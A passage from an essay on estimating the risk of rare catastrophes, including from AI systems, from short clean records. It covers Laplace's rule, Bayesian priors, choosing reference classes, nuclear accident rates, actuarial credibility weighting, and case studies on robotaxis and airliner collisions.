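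They then build a prior from what a radiologist would know. They set its mean at 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old one. The fitted prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients who had no reaction gives 0.042 reactions in about 195 patients, for a mean risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. When they keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's strength from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000, the upper limit never exceeds 0.4%.

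The 0.022% estimate is less reliable than the comparison with 1.8%. It is a seventh of the old agent's risk, even though the old agent would have caused no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. The estimate falls so steeply because the shape parameter is very small, 0.042, as happened with the earlier forecaster whose shape was 0.1. The same two judgements, a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance of being under 0.75%, also fit a second curve of the same family, equivalent to having seen about 0.22 reactions in 150 patients. After the same record, its mean is 0.07%, three times as high. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore ask for a third judgement, such as the median, to choose between the two curves.

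### The first positive

Winkler and his colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The screening programme had already tested about 13,000 newborns, all of whom had tested negative. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) calculated the probability that Casey had the disorder.

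If the test catches every real case, that probability is roughly

prevalence ÷ (prevalence + false-positive rate),

and nobody had yet seen a false positive. A rate of zero makes the disorder certain. The rule of three gives 3 in 13,000, which cuts the probability to 1.7%.

Assuming a high false-positive rate is cautious when judging the test but not when advising Casey's parents, because it makes her illness look less likely. After talking to the test's developers, Smith and colleagues chose a prior with a mean of one false positive in 1,000. Updating on the clean record lowered the mean to 1 in 14,000 and put the probability that Casey was ill at 5.3%, three times the "conservative" figure. A more confident prior with the same mean gave a rate of 1 in 2,300, and a vaguer prior with a lower mean gave 1 in 30,000. Those rates would put Casey's probability of illness at about 0.9% and 11%.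 Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy, so her result was the programme's first false positive.

AI developers face a similar calculation when a monitor that has never raised a false alarm flags an agent for the first time. Using an upper bound on the false-alarm rate would make the alarm look less serious than the evidence warrants.

### What the rule leaves out

Tom Davidson made the fullest case against Laplace's rule in a report on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts the count in 1956, when AI research began as a field. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Monthly trials raise the ten-year figure to 99%.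 Anyone in 1956 could have said that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but the rule ignores that knowledge. Sixty-four years without AGI only partly correct the mistake. In 2020 the rule still gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought too high for the same reason.

The objection is stronger for forecasts of a catastrophe in a system's first year or two, because a short record does less to correct a bad starting estimate. Engineers test a new airliner for years before it carries passengers, and a rule that gives even odds of disaster on the first flight ignores that testing.

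Sevilla and Erdil accept much of this. They warn that their formula will work badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, and they agree that methods that use background knowledge do better in practice. They defend the mechanical rule because it gives an estimate without the difficult judgements needed to choose a reference class. Davidson's own work illustrates that difficulty. He calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. When no past case resembles the new system, Laplace's rule is still useful as a check. A forecaster who arrives at 1 in 10,000 where the rule gives 1 in 3 should be able to say what knowledge explains the difference.

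Davidson's alternative keeps the arithmetic and replaces the starting point. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, the chance of the event on the first trial (1/N), and a number of "virtual successes", v, which sets how firmly to hold that first estimate. After n trials without the event, the chance on the next one is

1/(N + n/v).

This is the gamma update again, with shape v and a prior exposure of v × N trials. Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2 and v = 1. Changing the unit of time does not distort the estimate as long as the forecaster sets the first-trial chance from a longer span, for example a 10% chance in the first 20 years. Switching to monthly trials then increases the number of trials and lowers the starting chance of each, and the two changes cancel.

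To choose v, Davidson asks how much 50 failures should lower an estimate that was 1 in 100 on the first trial. With v = 0.1 the estimate falls to 1 in 600, which he finds far too large a change. With v = 10 it falls only to 1 in 105, which he finds too small a change. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, which give estimates between 1 in 200 and 1 in 150.

Davidson then picks a first-trial chance for AGI of about 1 in 300, based on examples such as technologies that whole scientific fields had set out to build. With v = 1 and yearly trials from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%, a fifth of Laplace's figure. Giving weight to other definitions of a trial, such as growth in computing power, raised his overall estimate to 8%. One weakness he lists is that the method excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. A catastrophe forecast built this way would likewise leave out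 any sign that the danger is growing.

When the record is short, the estimate depends almost entirely on the first-trial chance. Suppose a forecaster gives a new class of AI system a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in its first year. Two clean years lower the estimate to 1 in 102 with v = 1, and to 1 in 104 with v = 0.5. Laplace's rule with yearly trials would give 1 in 4 after the same two years.

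### When to use the rule

A forecaster can rely on the record alone when it contains much more exposure than any sensible prior would be worth. A component that has run a million times meets this condition if the runs varied enough to count as separate trials. A forecaster with no relevant knowledge can also rely on the record alone, but such ignorance is rare. Keynes gave an example of it when he asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a 50% chance of being true. Anyone who can describe an AI catastrophe already knows something about how hard it is to cause one.

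The rule of succession or one of its variants is being misused if the estimate changes when the forecaster switches from years to months, or if it would have been absurd on the first day. Forecasters can check the second by setting the record to zero before trusting later estimates. A forecast is also suspect if it reaches much further ahead than the record reaches back. For example, if a developer starts a fresh record with every new model, the formula t/(T + t), where T is the length of the clean record and t is the forecast period, gives a 92% chance of catastrophe within a year after each model's first clean month.

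Splitting the event into kinds causes similar trouble. Suppose a forecaster lists ten kinds of AI catastrophe, none of which has happened in one year of use. The formula gives each kind a 50% chance in the coming year, so the chance of at least one is 99.9% if the ten are independent. But if the forecaster treats "any of the ten" as a single event, the formula gives 50%. Zabell traces such contradictions to the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known to favour one. Davidson checked his own method in the same way, asking how many transformative technologies it would predict for the next decade if he applied it to every one that scientists are trying to build. That helped him set an upper limit on his first-trial chance.

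## Choosing a reference class

Davidson took his 1 in 300 from past projects that he judged similar to the search for AGI. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class, and its base rate, m, becomes the mean of the prior. But any system belongs to many classes. An AI agent that balances a power grid is a piece of control software, the successor to an earlier model, an autonomous machine and a new technology, and each of these classes has a different base rate.

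Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat a puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people in the crowd paid. The crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the Scouts. Forecasters seldom have enough information to settle such a conflict, but here the figures together show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred.

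The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice doesn't help with Alfred, because neither of his classes, Scouts and Canadians, contains the other. Narrowing a class also leaves less data. Roth and Tolbert point out that an insurer who counted only people identical to a customer in every way would find nobody to count. The narrowest class for a new AI system is the system itself, which has only the short, clean record that the forecaster was trying to supplement.

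In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, as well as people who define probability as a frequency. A Bayesian who lets statistics guide belief still has to choose which statistics to use, and one who accepts any consistent set of beliefs gets no guidance. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. For a forecaster, that means naming the reference class every time a probability appears.

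Choosing a reference class is easier when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models fit the data equally well but disagree about which patients will return within twelve weeks. Roth and Tolbert propose gathering the patients on whom the models disagree and counting how many came back. At least one model will be wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. Nobody can do this for a single catastrophe that hasn't happened.

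### Exchangeability

A reference class fits when its members are exchangeable with the new case, which means that nothing the forecaster knows in advance distinguishes their risk. Bruno de Finetti, who introduced the idea, called systems exchangeable if shuffling which system had which outcome never changes the probability the forecaster gives to a pattern of accidents. The systems may still have different true accident rates, as long as the forecaster cannot tell which ones are worse.

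Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as moving from a population to a new individual, and exchangeability is one of the two ways they give to justify that step. No formula can supply the judgement that the individual is exchangeable with members of the population. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, hold that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability and underlie all statistical work.

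According to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), assuming exchangeability commits an analyst in advance to ignoring the order of the results. Apostolakis, by then a commissioner of the NRC, gave an example in *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014) in which order plainly matters. He and Mosleh had argued in 1979 that judgement enters the likelihood as well as the prior.

An astronaut is about to fly the sixth in a series of similar missions, and one of the first five failed. If the missions are exchangeable, it doesn't matter which one failed, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure on the sixth at 2 in 7, or 29%. But most astronauts would rather the failure had been on the first mission than on the fifth, because four successful flights would then have tested the engineers' repair.

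An astronaut in the first version might therefore count only the four clean flights after the repair and get 1 in 6, or 17%. That is probably too low because, as with the Kahl relays, a repair removes only one way of failing. The right figure is between 17% and 29%, depending on how much of the risk the repair removed.

### Four presidents and one reactor

Apostolakis's other example is the US presidency. Assassins killed four presidents in the 211 years from 1789 to 2000, a rate of 0.019 a year. That is 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work and 59 times a police officer's. He denied that this rate applies to a modern president, because Lincoln's protection and a modern president's are not exchangeable.

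He is right about the class, but the modern risk is much harder to estimate. Counting from the end of 1901, after the third assassination, gives one death in 99 years, or 0.010 a year. Counting from the end of 1963 gives a clean record of 37 years, for which Laplace's rule gives 0.026 a year and the Jeffreys prior 0.013. Throwing out the old cases leaves too little data to support a much lower number. Any confidence that the risk has fallen to a firefighter's level must come from knowledge of how the Secret Service works.

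Apostolakis made the same argument about reactors. American light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind, had run for 3,839 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island. That gives a mean of 2.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 90% range from 0.14 to 7.8. These numbers match a gamma posterior with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 3,839. He rejected the estimate because the industry had changed. After Three Mile Island, regulators revamped operator training and staffing and upgraded the backup cooling requirements, and after Fukushima they required plants to prepare for disasters beyond those they were built to survive.

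He preferred plant models (probabilistic risk assessments). To build one, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, use the records of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often each sequence would occur, and add up the frequencies. Estimates for 61 American reactors averaged 4.7 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, less than a fifth of the figure from the accident record.

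A later report by the NRC staff took his side and showed how far the answer moves with the choice of class. These are some of the counts behind it:

| Class and accidents counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World power reactors, widest list of accidents | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| World power reactors, doubtful accidents removed | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
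| World power reactors, only Chernobyl and Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 2.8 |
| Boiling-water reactors with Fukushima's type of containment or its close relative | 3 | 1,900 | 16 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,839 | 2.6 |

The rates in the published estimates the staff reviewed ranged from about 1 to 20 per 10,000 reactor-years. The boiling-water row is especially suspect because its author defined the class after the Fukushima accident, around the reactors that had just melted, and a class defined around known accidents will have a high rate.

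### What plant models leave out

The American record cannot settle the argument. If the true rate had been 4.7 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years would still have been 17%, so one accident is only weak evidence for or against the plant models.

The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the American models. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counts eight reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years. If all the world's reactors had run at the models' average rate, the expected number would have been 0.7, and the chance of eight or more about one in a million. Counting Fukushima's three reactors as one accident leaves six, and the chance of six or more is still only about one in 10,000. Apostolakis could reply that an American plant model does not describe Chernobyl. But then either foreign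 and older reactors were far more dangerous than American ones are now, or the models leave something out.

There is good evidence that risk calculations have missed ways for reactors to fail. In 1966, General Electric calculated that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by multiplying the failure chances of three major subsystems, each put at one in a hundred per year. This assumes that the three fail independently. Raju applies the same reasoning to Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the rest, the chance of twelve failing together would be about one in 100 billion, but the tsunami disabled twelve at once.

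According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), the probability of a tsunami seriously damaging the Fukushima plant had been extremely small. For such cases, the sociologist Lee Clarke recommends asking what is possible as well as what is probable. His approach doesn't produce an accident rate, but it may add to the list of accident sequences.

The NRC staff's history of the method describes two more omissions in early analyses. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study treated fire only in passing, and engineers built detailed fire models after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year. Analysts also concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study showed that the risk during shutdown could be comparable. Models also depend on honest records. The Asia-Pacific Journal (2023) reports that TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, had admitted to a widespread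 cover-up of cracks in the steel shrouds around its reactor cores.

Apostolakis's argument also has the weakness that every serious accident leads to reforms, so if reform makes an accident irrelevant, no accident will ever count. After each one, the industry would start again with a clean record and a model that gives a low estimate of risk. Yet Fukushima happened more than thirty years after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island.

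Plant models are clearly better than the accident record for comparing plants or finding a plant's weak points. They also depend on a reference class, because they assume that a pump in one plant is exchangeable with similar pumps elsewhere. The NRC staff consider this approximately true. The accident record is an independent check on the models' estimates of total risk. The staff partly accept this, saying that a large gap between the modelled risk and the record should prompt modellers to re-examine their methods.

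AI forecasters have less choice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that classical risk assessment needs failure modes that engineers can identify in advance. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reach decisions by processes that are hard to inspect. Some researchers have adapted the method for AI, but their framework produces bands of risk, not a rate that a forecaster could use in place of a base rate.

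### Candidate classes for a new AI system

*Earlier versions of the same system* resemble the new one most closely in design, training and staff. They provide no base rate, because none has caused a catastrophe, and adding their exposure to the new system's record only lowers the upper limit on the risk. Even that requires the versions to be exchangeable. With reactors, most known changes since Three Mile Island were meant to reduce the risk, so an estimate from the old record is probably too high. A new AI version usually has both safety improvements and greater abilities, so a forecaster can't be sure whether such an estimate is too high or too low.

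*Other safety-critical software* has published targets. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions in electronic systems, has four levels. For a system in continuous use, the strictest level allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about a 1 in 11,000 chance per year. The loosest allows up to one per 100,000 hours, or about 8% a year. These are goals, so they share the plant models' weakness, and actual products have done far worse. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty control software, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987, when eleven machines were in use. Most such software also does one job that its designers can specify and test, while an AI agent that takes on whatever its users ask has no comparable specification.

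*Driverless cars* have the best accident data of any autonomous machine. By March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 220 million miles without a human at the wheel. It reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than would be expected from average human drivers over the same distance, a 94% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo, or one per roughly 74 million miles, compared with about 50 for human drivers. By June, Waymo had driven over 270 million miles and put the reduction at 95%. The reduction is smaller when all crashes are counted. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

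A rate per mile doesn't apply to an agent that writes software or runs a warehouse, but a forecaster might carry over the ratio between the autonomous and human rates. If human operators cause a certain kind of disaster at a known rate, these figures suggest that a mature autonomous system might cause it between a twentieth and a third as often. I would be wary of relying on that estimate, because Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes, and one car can kill only a few people, while a flaw in an AI model affects every copy. The reference class should also include failures such as Cruise, a rival company that lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's figures don't include Cruise's miles.

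*New hazardous technologies in their first decade* match the forecaster's situation best in one respect, since nobody yet knows how such a system fails. The natural unit is the technology, and the base rate is the share of technologies that had a catastrophe within ten years. That share depends heavily on what the list includes. The Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in flight three times within two years of entering service, whereas Concorde's first decade was clean. Commercial reactors had a clean first decade on Raju's list, which begins in 1969, but the widest list in the NRC report includes a partial melt in 1959 at an experimental reactor that fed the grid.

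A list of hazardous technologies drawn up from memory will contain too many disasters, since people call a technology hazardous partly because it went wrong. A forecaster could avoid this by starting from a list made when the technologies were new, such as the new activities that a regulator licensed or an insurer agreed to cover, and then finding out what happened to each. The technologies on such a list would still differ enormously in exposure. For example, the first decade of a few dozen reactors in the 1950s is not comparable to that of an AI service with millions of users.

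### Picking the class that suits the conclusion

Someone who expects AI to be dangerous can compare it with the arrival of humans among the other apes, while someone who doesn't can compare it with electricity or the internet. Forecasters call this back-and-forth reference class tennis. Because of it, some critics dismiss base rates for AI altogether, as a way to justify a conclusion already reached.

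Defenders of reference classes reply that people who start from base rates tend to do better in forecasting tournaments than people who reason only from the details of the case. That evidence comes mostly from questions with many precedents and answers that arrive within a few years, so it supports starting from base rates more than it supports any particular class for AI. A better defence is that naming a class lets opponents ask whether its members are exchangeable with the new system, which they cannot do with a number that came from intuition.

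Dividing the work between people can limit a forecaster's freedom to choose the reference class. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to list past cases, rate how similar each was to the present one, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. A separate administrator then derived the forecast. On eight real conflicts, this method predicted the decisions correctly 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts without it, which was little better than chance. Predicting which of a few decisions people will make is very different from estimating the rate of a rare catastrophe, but the same division of labour is easy to use for both.

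People who disagree about the risk of a catastrophe should each propose reference classes and write down the membership rules before anyone looks up a rate. A rule like "every reactor that ever fed a grid" makes clear which cases count, while "technologies like AI" is vague enough to let people choose cases by their outcomes. Someone other than the proposers should then collect the rates. Nobody can be fully blind to the rates, since everyone has heard of Chernobyl, so proposers should also ask whether they would have kept a class if its rate had been ten times higher or lower.

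The group then scores each class for fit, using questions settled beforehand. Would the catastrophe come about in a similar way? Can exposure be measured in the same unit for both cases? Have known changes since then raised or lowered the risk? Did anyone select the cases because of how they turned out? The group uses the scores to give each class a weight, which is the probability that the class describes the new system, and the weights add up to one. There is no formula for turning scores into weights, and two careful groups will choose different ones.

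Keeping several reference classes matters most when their rates are far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a class with 0.01 catastrophes a year and 10% to one with 0.3. The average rate is 0.039, of which the unlikely class contributes 0.03. Averaging the logarithms of the rates instead would give 0.014, which is too low if the weights are probabilities. Two years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 98% under the safer class and 55% under the more dangerous one, so Bayes' rule cuts the dangerous class's weight from 10% to 5.9% and the average rate to 0.027. A forecaster who used only the safer class and treated its rate as certain would have estimated 0.01 both before and after those two years.

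The forecaster should publish the range, 0.01 to 0.3, next to the average, along with the average when each class is left out. Leaving out the dangerous class here would cut the initial estimate by about three-quarters. Readers can then see that the judgement to argue about is whether the dangerous class deserves a weight of 1%, 10% or 30%.

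## Weighting the record against the base rate: actuarial credibility

A forecaster who has settled on a base rate still has to decide how far the system's own clean record should pull the estimate away from it. Insurers have worked on this decision for more than a century. Between 1911 and 1920, American states began to require employers to insure their workers against injury, and insurers had to set premiums for large companies from very little data. According to Goldman, in *Bayes' Gift*, a committee under Albert Whitney concluded in 1918 that each premium should combine the employer's own record with the experience of its industry. Actuaries still use the committee's formula:

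estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × base rate.

The own rate is the number of accidents on the record divided by the exposure. The credibility, Z, is the weight given to the own rate, between 0 and 1, and the base rate gets the remaining 1 − Z. A clean record has an own rate of zero, so the estimate is (1 − Z) × base rate. If Z is 0.3, the estimate is 30% below the base rate. The effect of a clean record therefore depends entirely on how the forecaster sets Z.

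Z also depends on what the forecast is for. *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (Longley-Cook, 1962) gives the example of fire reports from Oregon, which should get high credibility in setting Oregon's insurance rates and lower credibility in setting New York's. Similarly, an AI agent's clean record in office work should count for less in a forecast about chemical plants than in one about office work.

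### The rule of 1,082 claims

The older way to set Z starts from the number of claims an insurer would need before it could ignore the base rate altogether, which actuaries call full credibility (Z = 1). Suppose the expected number of claims is N, and claims arise independently at a steady rate. The standard deviation of the actual number is then √N, and 90% of the time the actual number falls within 1.645 standard deviations of N. For that margin to be no more than 5% of N,

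1.645 × √N ≤ 0.05 × N, so N ≥ (1.645/0.05)² = 1,082.

Longley-Cook admitted that both percentages are arbitrary. Accuracy to within 10% instead of 5% requires only 271 claims, while accuracy to within 2.5% with 99% probability requires 10,623. He thought the exact standard mattered less than applying the same one to every class of business.

Records with fewer than 1,082 claims get partial credibility, usually Z = √(claims/1,082), so 271 claims have a credibility of one half. A clean record has no claims and gets a credibility of zero, however long it is. Using the expected number of claims instead avoids the zero, but credibility stays low when few claims are expected. If the base rate implies three catastrophes over the period of a clean record, the chance of such a record is only 5% if the base rate is right. Yet Z is √(3/1,082), or about 5%, so the estimate is only about 5% below the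 base rate. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, full credibility would take about 10.8 million reactor-years, some 700 times the world total in Raju's count.

The rule is reasonable for car insurance, where an insurer wants to know a rate to within a few percent. A catastrophe forecaster instead wants to know whether the rate might be ten times lower than the base rate, and a record can be good evidence about that without giving a precise estimate of the rate.

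### Deriving the weight

In the 1960s Hans Bühlmann in Switzerland and Allen Mayerson in the United States gave credibility a firmer mathematical basis. Suppose the systems in a reference class have different true rates, with mean m and variance v. The forecaster wants the Z that makes the average squared error of the estimate as small as possible. There are two sources of error:

- The own rate is noisy. For a system with true rate r, the observed rate over exposure T has variance r/T, which averages m/T across the class.
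- The base rate ignores what is particular to the system. Its average squared distance from the system's true rate is v.

These errors are uncorrelated, so the average squared error of the blend is

Z² × m/T + (1 − Z)² × v.

This is smallest when Z × m/T = (1 − Z) × v, which gives the Bühlmann form:

Z = T/(T + K), where K = m/v.

K is the amount of exposure at which the record gets the same weight as the base rate. If the systems in the class are nearly alike, v is small, K is large, and a short record gets little weight.

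With a gamma prior, the mean is a/b and the variance is a/b², so K = (a/b)/(a/b²) = b, the prior exposure. After a clean record the estimate is

(1 − Z) × m = b/(b + T) × a/b = a/(b + T),

which is the posterior mean from Bayes' rule. Mayerson, in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, credits this discovery to the actuary Arthur Bailey. For priors of most other shapes, the credibility formula only approximates Bayes' rule.

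Longley-Cook rejected the simpler idea of adding new claims to old ones, because an insurer rarely knows how many claims an old rate rests on, and judgement or the passage of time may have altered the rate. K supplies the missing number by turning the old rate into pseudo-data. But someone has to choose v, and Mayerson observes that actuaries had never asked how much confidence they had in their current rates. Whitney knew in 1918 that K should vary from case to case but fixed it for simplicity.

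The choice matters because K depends on the square of the spread. In a version for yes-or-no trials, Mayerson uses an accident rate of 0.10. The prior is worth 3,597 observations if the rate's standard deviation is 0.005, and 222 if it is 0.02.

### Forty power grids

Suppose a developer's AI agents have run 40 regional power grids for eighteen months without a major blackout, a clean record of 60 grid-years. Comparable control systems have averaged one major blackout per 100 grid-years. The table shows how the record changes that base rate under three assumptions about how much true blackout rates vary among such systems. The last column gives the chance of at least one blackout in the next year of operation (40 grid-years).

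| Standard deviation of rates, per 100 grid-years | K (grid-years) | Z | Estimate, per 100 grid-years | Chance of a blackout in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,111 | 5% | 0.95 | 31% |
| 1 | 100 | 37.5% | 0.63 | 20% |
| 3 | 11 | 84% | 0.16 | 5% |

All three forecasters have the same base rate and the same record, but their estimates for the coming year range from 5% to 31%. Applying the 1,082-claim rule to the 0.6 blackouts expected from the base rate gives a Z of about 2% and an estimate of 0.98 times the base rate. This is close to the first row of the table, so anyone who uses the rule is in effect assuming that all such systems are nearly alike.

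A single blackout would reverse the order of the estimates, making them 1.03, 1.25 and 1.56 per 100 grid-years. The forecaster in the bottom row, who was the most reassured by the clean record, would then have the highest estimate. The 60 grid-years don't show which row is right, although data on related systems can sometimes narrow the choice.

### A forecast of airliner collisions

In 1954, the head of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Longley-Cook, for the chance that two passenger planes would collide in midair. As far as Longley-Cook knew, there had been no such collision in the previous five years. His own textbook rule for credibility would have given that record no weight.

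Goldman reports that he gathered data on airline accidents of all kinds and replied on 6 January 1955. He expected "anything from 0 to 4" collisions over the next ten years, thought the risk too large to leave out of the price, and called reinsurance, in which other insurers take on part of the loss, essential. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. On 16 December 1960 planes from the same two airlines collided over New York, killing 134, six of them on the ground.

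Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, shows that Laplace's uniform prior, with yearly trials, could produce a similar forecast. After five clean years, the chance of a collision is 1/7 (14.3%) in the next year, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 62.5%. There is also a 94% chance that at most four of those ten years will have a collision.

The match with Longley-Cook's range may be a coincidence, since he started from accident data and the uniform prior uses none. In credibility terms, the uniform prior is a base rate of one collision every two years, with K equal to two years. Five clean years then have a Z of 5/7, so the estimate is 2/7 of 50%, or about 14% a year.

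The record was also less clean than the story suggests. In 1961 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), then the US airline regulator, completed a list of midair collisions since 1938. It includes eight from 1950 to 1954 that involved airliners, two of them between two airliners. In November 1951 two DC-4s on training flights collided near Oakland, California, and three people died. In August 1953 a United and an American Airlines plane, both on scheduled passenger flights, collided at Michigan City, Indiana, but no one died. In November 1949, two months before this five-year period, an Eastern Airlines DC-4 had collided with a P-38 fighter at Washington, and all 55 people on the airliner died.

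Jaffe (2013), in *Actuaries as Heroes*, quotes the forecast as covering "air carrier-to-air carrier collisions", which would include Oakland and Michigan City. If the forecast covered only fatal collisions between scheduled passenger flights, the CAB list is clean for 17 years. Here is Gesmann's method applied to each reading:

| Event counted | Record for 1950–54, and chance of at least one in the next ten years | Record for 1938–54, and chance of at least one in the next ten years |
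|---|---|---|
| Fatal collision of two scheduled passenger flights | none; 62.5% | none; 36% |
| Any collision of two airliners | two; 96% | three; 85% |

The well-known 62.5% is one of four defensible answers. The longer record gives lower figures partly because counting by calendar year gives 1938 the same weight as 1954, when there was far more air travel.

### Pricing driverless cars

Actuaries now face a similar task with robotaxis. In *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), all five of them Cruise employees, consider an imaginary company that plans to drive 125 million miles in 2023. They first calculate a price per mile from its components. At one collision per 100,000 miles, the company would have 1,250 collisions. It is at least partly liable in 60% of them, and 20% of those injure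 somebody, which leaves 150 injury claims. At about $171,000 each, the claims cost $25.7 million, or 21 cents a mile.

The company also has eighteen months of its own experience, with 200 injury claims that cost 15 cents a mile. Because claims vary in size as well as number, Otuteye and colleagues use a stricter standard for full credibility, 4,713 claims, so Z is √(200/4,713), or 20.6%. The software keeps changing and old collisions may no longer be possible, so they then multiply Z by exp(−0.2 × 1.75), or about 0.70, where 0.2 is a chosen yearly rate of decay and 1.75 is the number of years from the middle of the record to the middle of the forecast period. The final Z is 14.5%, and the blended price is 20 cents a mile.

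The decay hardly matters here, since it raises the price only from 19.8 cents to 20.1 cents. The 21-cent starting price matters far more, and it is based on a target for miles per collision. Otuteye and colleagues advise actuaries to include expected safety improvements in that target. Reducing Z therefore shifts weight from the cars' record to the company's expectations of how they will perform.

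*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. NAMIC, an association of American insurers, still wanted credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members priced automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

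Their caution is sensible about costs, because a car that crashes less often may be much more expensive to repair. It is harder to justify for the frequency of serious crashes if a credible record requires 1,082 claims. Waymo's roughly 3 serious crashes would get a Z of 5%, although human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. Under that rule, a fleet's record counts for less the better the fleet is at preventing accidents. With the Bühlmann form, if the standard deviation of the rates across fleets equals their average, K is about 4.4 million miles and Waymo's Z is 98%. That assumes its future miles will resemble its past ones, which is in doubt given the IIHS's use of the word "narrow".

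### Where credibility fails

After a clean record, the formula can only lower the estimate from the base rate, even when the base rate was too low. If the true rate for the grid agents were three blackouts per 100 grid-years instead of one, they would still have a 17% chance of 60 clean grid-years. The forecaster in the middle row of the grid table would then lower the estimate from 1 to 0.63 when the true rate was 3.

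The older method leaves out this danger because it treats the base rate as exactly known. Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, limit the error from both the record and the base rate, and find that sometimes no value of Z is acceptable. Suppose the forecaster wants a 90% probability that the estimate for the power grids is within 5% of the true rate, and the base rate is uncertain by about 30%. One of their formulas, which relies on an approximation that is crude for so few expected events, limits the record's weight to at most about 2% and the base rate's to at most about 10%, but the two weights must add up to 100%. They expect this result when insurers cover a completely new type of event. A forecast is still possible, since 5% accuracy is a standard for pricing, and an estimate within a factor of three would help someone decide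 whether to keep running the grids. But the forecaster should carry the uncertainty in the base rate into the answer, as the weighted reference classes in the previous section do.

A drifting rate causes a different error. The decay in the Cruise paper moves weight from an old record to the base rate, which works if someone has kept the base rate up to date. If AI agents become more capable every few months and their catastrophe rate rises, discounting the old record raises the estimate towards the base rate but never above it. A forecaster who expects the risk to grow has to raise the base rate directly and justify the increase.

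Credibility weighting also relies on errors averaging out. Bailey pointed out that casualty insurers set thousands of rates and revise them often, so they can accept errors in single rates as long as the total is about right. An insurer that charges too little this year can charge more next year, provided this year's losses don't bankrupt it. By late 2004, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the passenger claims from one fatal airliner accident could reach $1.5 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 2% a year, a premium of $30 million covers the average annual loss, but an insurer with $500 million in reserves would fail in the year of the accident even though its estimate of the rate was correct.

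Longley-Cook's answer was reinsurance, which works as long as the losses don't all arrive together. Jaffe repeats a story about an insurer that limited how many of its executives could travel on one plane. Several of them booked seats on two different flights out of Los Angeles, and the two planes collided over the Grand Canyon. The executives had missed both flights because a meeting ran late. Otuteye and colleagues see a similar problem in their own model, which treats each robotaxi claim as independent although, in principle, the same software drives the whole fleet.

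## Learning the prior from related technologies: hierarchical models

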